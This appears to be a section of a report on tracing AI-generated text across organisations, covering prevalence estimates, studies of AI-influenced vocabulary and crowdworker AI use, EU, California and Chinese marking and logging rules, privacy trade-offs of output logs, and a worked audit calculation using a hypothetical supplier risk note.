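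Estimates for scientific papers vary just as widely. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) concludes that around 10 per cent of papers published in 2024 showed signs of AI help. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) reports that the share among full papers from four publishers rose from 12 per cent in 2023 to 57 per cent in 2025.

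| Collection | Date | Method | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages, all languages | August 2026 | Detectors, corrected for errors (Visokay and colleagues) | 24% |
| Web pages, English | July 2026 | One detector, uncorrected (Pew Research Center) | about 10% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | Word frequencies (*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*) | at least 13.5% |
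| Full papers, four publishers | 2025 | Overlap of distributions (*Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*) | 57% |
| LinkedIn posts over 250 words | 2026 | Pangram's claim, from its own analysis (PYMNTS) | over 40% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Pangram counted only posts it classified as fully AI-generated, while the web estimate by Visokay and colleagues includes edited text. Writers also have more opportunities to use AI in a full paper than in an abstract.

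Pew Research Center found signs of AI in more than a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date and they are not a random sample. A developer who trains the successor mainly on recent pages should therefore expect a higher AI share than the web-wide average. Any of these figures gives only a starting probability that the manufacturer's own page contains AI text.

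### When a person puts it in their own words

Suppose an employee reads the risk note and later tells a colleague, "I'd avoid them, they're running out of money." The colleague puts this in a memo. The memo now contains the note's claim, but a detector would correctly classify it as human-written.

A lineage record could keep part of this link. The database could log that the employee opened the note, and the colleague could name her as the source. A writing tool can record more, including how many of the words came from the model, as was done for the 258 co-written texts. But no software records what the employee remembered, so the link between the note and her remark depends on her account.

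Researchers have looked for a broader effect of this kind in speech, where people can't paste in a chatbot's words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had labelled unscripted, in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024, since extended). For each word typical of ChatGPT, they built a comparison from words that aren't typical of it but had followed the same trend in use before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44 per cent more science and technology episodes than the comparison predicted. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

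*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) found a weaker pattern in 22.1 million words from 17 podcasts. AI-favoured words became moderately more common overall, while their synonyms didn't. "Delve" rose by 47 per cent, close to the figure in the larger study. But it rose only from about three uses per million words to four, too few to rule out chance. "Crucial" and "realm", which models also favour, became significantly less common.

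Other explanations are possible. Anderson and colleagues point out that many of these words were already becoming more popular, so models may have picked up a trend that people started. "Align" may have spread because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. To test for an existing trend, Yakura and colleagues repeated their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release and found no comparable rise. But the classifier they used to filter out scripted episodes was only about 90 per cent accurate, so some probably remain, and a chatbot may have written some of the scripts.

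In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" later fell to 15 per cent below the comparison level. By then the word had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. People may therefore respond to AI text by avoiding its words, and a search for shared vocabulary would miss this influence.

The stronger causal evidence comes from an experiment with 496 people. Each played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that the researchers had told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58 per cent of the time and the alternative 23 per cent. The researchers chose the words at random, so an existing trend can't explain the difference. However, the test covered only one session.

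Yakura and colleagues could connect the chatbot's words to the participants' speech because they had recorded which word each person saw. Outside an experiment, a chat log could show that a podcast host had read "delve" many times, but not that any one reading led the host to say it. Asking the host would seldom help, since only 15 of the 496 participants noticed the chatbot's word choice.

### When an opinion becomes a score

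Suppose a second model reads the risk note and rates the supplier's risk at 8 out of 10. If the database saves only the 8, a detector has no wording to examine, and by the log₂ N limit a ten-point score carries at most 3.3 bits. A lineage record could still keep the link, since the database only has to store the identity of the note, the rating model and its instructions next to the score.

Companies and researchers pay online workers to rate texts and answer surveys, and the ratings may later train a model. A rating is harder to trace to an AI when the worker privately asked a chatbot for it. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West used keystrokes and a text classifier to estimate that 33 to 46 per cent of workers had used a language model on one summarising task.

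Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had better evidence because they obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers and matched them by time to the workers' 712,930 submissions. They then used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had supplied or materially contributed to an answer. About 68 per cent of the workers had used ChatGPT at least once, but it had contributed to only 1 per cent of submissions.

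The two studies can both be right. Summarising is an obvious task to give a chatbot, and one study measured a share of workers on that single task, while the other measured a share of submissions across more than 127,000 studies. The 1 per cent figure is also uncertain. Most of the workers used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have, but choosing people who used ChatGPT every week may have raised the result.

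More than half of the assisted submissions involved a choice, a rating or an exact answer. Prolific's detector checks only open-ended text, so it could not have found AI help with these answers. Sehgal and colleagues show that such answers can be linked to ChatGPT chats by matching records, but only if someone has both the chat history and the submission times. Even then, the records don't prove that a worker entered the answer ChatGPT gave.

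### When many outputs become one average

An average is even harder to trace to its sources, because countless sets of scores can produce the same figure. How AI answers shift it depends on how they differ from the human ones. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation in which AI help with 10 per cent of responses reduced an experiment's measured effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. This would be expected if the assisted responses showed no effect, since 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. In another projection, AI help with 4.4 per cent of responses raised a result by 2.3 percentage points.

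If the lineage record keeps the individual scores, though, an average is one of the easiest results to trace. Suppose the manufacturer refuses any supplier whose average risk score is above 7.25. Ten AI assessments of the supplier average 7.4, and the one based on the risk note is a 10. The other nine average (74 − 10) / 9, or about 7.1, so the supplier would pass without that assessment. The auditor can calculate this exactly without rerunning any model. If the manufacturer saved only the 7.4, nobody can tell whether the note changed the decision.

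## Who holds the records and keys needed to follow an output between organisations

The manufacturer can recalculate an average score from its own database. To follow the risk note further, an investigator needs evidence from several organisations, which may not know about each other and may have good reasons not to share it.

### What each organisation can answer alone

| Holder | Evidence | Question the holder can answer alone |
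|---|---|---|
| Provider of the original model | Logs of requests and answers; watermark key | Did one of our models help to write this text? |
| Manufacturer, running the agent | Tool and memory logs; saved notes | Did the agent read the note before it refused the bid? |
| Manufacturer, as publisher | Page history; web-server logs | What did the page say on a given day, and which known crawlers fetched it? |
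| Crawler's operator | Page addresses, dates and stored copies | Did we collect this page? |
| Successor's developer | Training corpus, filtering records and model weights | Did the training set contain this text? |

The supplier has only its refusal letter, so it can't answer any of these questions without help.

To show that an AI-written note led to the refusal, the supplier needs at least the manufacturer's agent log, which records that the agent read the note. If the database doesn't name the note's author, the supplier also needs the provider to search its logs or test the note for a watermark. Rerunning the agent without the note also depends on the provider of the agent's model, which may have retired the version the agent used.

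On the training path, the developer can search its corpus for the note, but only after someone supplies the text or the page's address. A search for the address of the manufacturer's page will find nothing if the developer removed duplicates and kept another site's copy.

In the example, the same company provided the original model and trains the successor, so it has the watermark key, the corpus and the weights. If a rival had trained a model on the note, the first company would have the key and the rival would have the weights. They could still test the rival's model for a trace of the watermark without sharing the key or the weights, because the key's owner needs only the model's predictions. The rival could return false predictions, so a court might prefer a neutral expert to run the model.

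An investigator can connect two organisations' records only if the records share a value. Providers commonly return an identifier with each answer. If the manufacturer saves that identifier with the note, the provider can find the matching log entry without searching everything its customers wrote.

### The EU's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the outputs in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as AI-generated. This requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, but the amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave providers until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August. The law firm William Fry confirms in *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) that this transition is over.

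Many AI outputs still have no mark. Interia's *Unia rozszerza zakazy dla AI. Gigantyczne kary za łamanie przepisów* (2026), a Polish news article, reports that providers don't have to mark content generated before 2 August 2026. It also reports that the European Commission exempts source code and communication solely between IT systems. If a model writes a risk note straight into a database that only agents read, the note may therefore not need a mark.

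The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out the practical details. The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI or DeepSeek. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duty, and the Commission says they must show that their own methods are adequate. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

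The code requires signatories to watermark free text longer than 200 tokens but exempts "very short text". A 60-word risk note has about 80 tokens, so it probably needs no watermark. If the provider delivers the note in a file that supports metadata, such as a PDF, the provider must still attach a signed statement that the content is AI-generated. The code only encourages providers to add the system's name, the company's name and the time.

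The code by Bontcheva and colleagues does not require each output to have its own number, so a mark that meets the code need not lead back to a particular request. Providers may log outputs to make them easier to recognise later. If they do, the logs must exclude prompts, users must be able to control what the provider logs and for how long, and the provider must delete the outputs once they have served their purpose.

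Signatories must offer a detector at no charge, but the code lets them restrict the detector for free text to verified experts, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. A journalist with access could still test the refusal letter on the supplier's behalf and download a signed result containing a hash of the letter, an identifier for the detector and the time. The provider must delete the letter immediately after the test, but a court could use the hash to check which text the journalist submitted.

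An investigator with an anonymous text also has to guess which provider's detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their detectors work together, for example through a joint service or a publicly readable signal in the content that identifies the right detector. A provider that withdraws its detector without replacing it must give it to the authorities, who should then still be able to test old texts after a company closes.

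The publisher has a separate duty to disclose that AI generated a published text on a matter of public interest, unless a person reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). If one of the manufacturer's employees checked the note before publication, the page may need no visible label. A crawler could then collect a short AI-written note with neither a watermark nor a label, even though everyone had followed the rules.

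### Logs and explanations for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules would help the supplier more than a watermark would, but they cover only high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 21, authorities can ask the provider for access to the logs, but the supplier has no general right to see them.

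These duties don't apply yet. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and checking an individual's creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Annex III probably doesn't cover a purchasing agent that compares companies, but it might if the supplier were a sole trader and the agent assessed her personal creditworthiness.

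Even for a listed system, six months is a short time to keep logs. Suppose a model writes a note in December, an agent uses it to refuse a bid in April, and the supplier complains in August. If each company deletes its logs after exactly six months, the log of the refusal still exists, but the log of the note's creation was deleted in June.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on the output of a system listed in Annex III has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It could do so without revealing that a different model wrote one of the documents the system read, so the right may not extend to identifying that model.

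It is also unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amending law postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk but doesn't mention Article 86, which was due to apply from August 2026. The right may therefore take effect before the rules that determine which systems it covers.

### Training summaries, and the rules in California and China

| Rule | What companies must record | Who may see it | Link it leaves missing |
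|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | A summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model | Everyone | Most individual pages |
| California's Assembly Bill 2013 | A summary of training datasets, including whether the developer used synthetic data | Everyone | Individual pages |
| California's AI Transparency Act | A hidden record in AI-made images, video and audio | Anyone, through the provider's free detection tool | All text |
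| China's labelling measures of 2025 | A visible label, and metadata inside the file | Everyone for the label; anyone who has the file for the metadata | Text that someone copies out of the file |

Developers have had to publish the EU summary for new models since August 2025, and must do so for older ones from August 2027. Under the Commission's template, they name their large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10 per cent by volume. A castings manufacturer's website would rarely be among those domains. Developers also report synthetic data they made for training, but the successor's developer didn't make the risk note for that purpose and may not know that an AI wrote it. California's summary, which developers have had to publish since January 2026, has the same gap.

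California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires the largest providers to record their name, the system's version, the time and a unique identifier. The Act's provisions on marking and detection refer only to images, video and audio, although *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) describes it as covering text. If the manufacturer published its note with an AI-made picture, the note could therefore lack the record attached to the picture. From 2027, large platforms must also avoid removing such records where technically feasible.

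China's measures come closest to recording a file's path between organisations. The provider puts its name or code and a content number in the file's metadata, and a platform that distributes the file adds its own name or code and another number. An investigator with the file could identify both companies. If a user asks for a version without the visible label, the provider must log who received it and keep the log for at least six months. The record stops at distribution, and a developer that trains on the file has no duty to list the content number in a public record of its training data.

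### Following the text or following its user

Tracing an output to the request that produced it requires a link between the text and an account, and that link can expose whoever made the request. Suppose an employee uses a chatbot to draft an anonymous complaint about her employer and posts it online. If every output contained a serial number, the employer could read the number and try to obtain the matching account from the provider through a lawsuit, a bribe or a data breach.

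A provider could reduce the risk by storing a keyed hash of every run of eight consecutive words instead of the text itself. A 60-word note has 53 such runs, and changing one word affects at most eight of them, so the provider could still recognise a lightly edited copy. Staff couldn't read the log to learn what customers had written, although anyone allowed to submit texts for matching could check whether a guessed text was in it. A match would still identify the user if the provider stored the account with the hashes. Without the account, a match would show only that the provider's model wrote the text, which a watermark can often show without any log.

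Deleting the records also has drawbacks, often for someone who had no say in the decision. Under the code, users control what the provider logs. For the risk note, the user is the manufacturer, which has a reason to delete evidence that could help the supplier. The amending law lets the AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory body, order companies within its remit to keep data it needs to check compliance. But such an order can't restore deleted logs, and the AI Office may use the information it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

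In May 2025, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that this overrode the choices of users who had deleted their chats. Most of those users had nothing to do with the case, but the publishers couldn't know which conversations contained their articles until someone had searched them. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended that September.

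Storage is a small part of the burden of keeping records. As an invented example, a provider that gives a billion answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, would need about 360 terabytes to keep six months of them. An agent's log takes more space if it includes every document the agent read, and those documents may contain other people's secrets. The longer a provider keeps its records, the more there is for thieves, litigants and curious staff to find.

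Edwards also objects that platforms might begin to treat the presence or absence of a watermark as evidence that a text is deceptive or untrue, even if the watermarks identify nobody. She compares watermarks with vehicle registration, since the registered keeper of a car may not have been driving it. According to a UK parliamentary briefing she cites, no major platform had started to filter content by watermark in 2026.

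For the risk note, the least intrusive arrangement is probably for the manufacturer to save the provider's request identifier in its own database while the provider keeps the matching log for a limited time. Nobody could then trace the published page to an account from its wording alone. The supplier would need a court or regulator to obtain the identifier from the manufacturer, which is slow but protects the author of the anonymous complaint. This arrangement fails if the manufacturer deletes the identifier before then, so it works best where the law also sets a minimum retention period for records of consequential decisions.

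### One audit from end to end

Suppose the successor's developer finds a suspicious passage in its corpus. To learn which model call produced it, the developer has to work backward through five links. In this invented example, half of the AI passages in the corpus come from formal reports that companies published in full, and the other half are short excerpts that employees edited and pasted into other pages.

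| Link | Holder | All passages | Formal reports | Pasted excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The corpus record gives the page's address | Successor's developer | 70% | 90% | 50% |
| The archive still has the page as collected | Crawler's operator | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| The test finds a watermark, which shows which provider to ask | Owner of the key | 50% | 85% | 15% |
| The page history leads to the saved note and its request identifier | Publisher | 80% | 95% | 65% |
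| The log of the model call still exists | Provider | 60% | 90% | 30% |
| All five, multiplied | | 15% | 62% | 1% |

For all passages together, the multiplication is

0.70 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.15

This suggests that the developer can trace about 15 per cent of the passages. Yet the two kinds of passage are equally common, so the true share is the average of 62 and 1, or about 32 per cent. The first calculation is wrong because it treats the links as independent. A formal report is long enough for the watermark test and is also more likely to have a page history and a surviving log, so the successes tend to occur together. The correct calculation uses each link's success rate among the passages that passed all the earlier links:

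P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The 32 per cent figure is a poor guide to any one case, because a developer will probably succeed in tracing a formal report but almost certainly fail to trace a pasted excerpt.

Multiplying the rates can also overestimate the share of outputs that have both a log and a watermark. Suppose a provider keeps full logs only for its older models and watermarks only the outputs of its newer ones, and each group produces half of the provider's outputs. Multiplying the two rates gives 25 per cent, but no output has both.

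Correlated failures have the opposite effect on backup methods, where an investigator needs only one to work. Suppose a watermark test, a search for shared wording and a search of hashed phrases each miss 30 per cent of copies. If their failures were independent, only 2.7 per cent of copies would escape all three. But a thorough rewrite defeats all three. If rewriting caused every failure, they would all miss the same 30 per cent, and the second and third methods would add nothing. A request identifier in the manufacturer's database would be a more useful backup because it would fail for different reasons.

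The organisations could avoid these assumptions by testing the whole chain. They could publish 100 AI-written notes of known origin, in the same mix of formats as real ones, wait for the crawler to collect them, and count how many the developer can trace back to the right model call. If it traced 32, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 9 percentage points. The test would also show which link failed for each note. However, all the holders would have to agree to take part, and the notes would have to circulate for as long as real ones do before anyone asks about them, because after only a week nearly every log would still exist.
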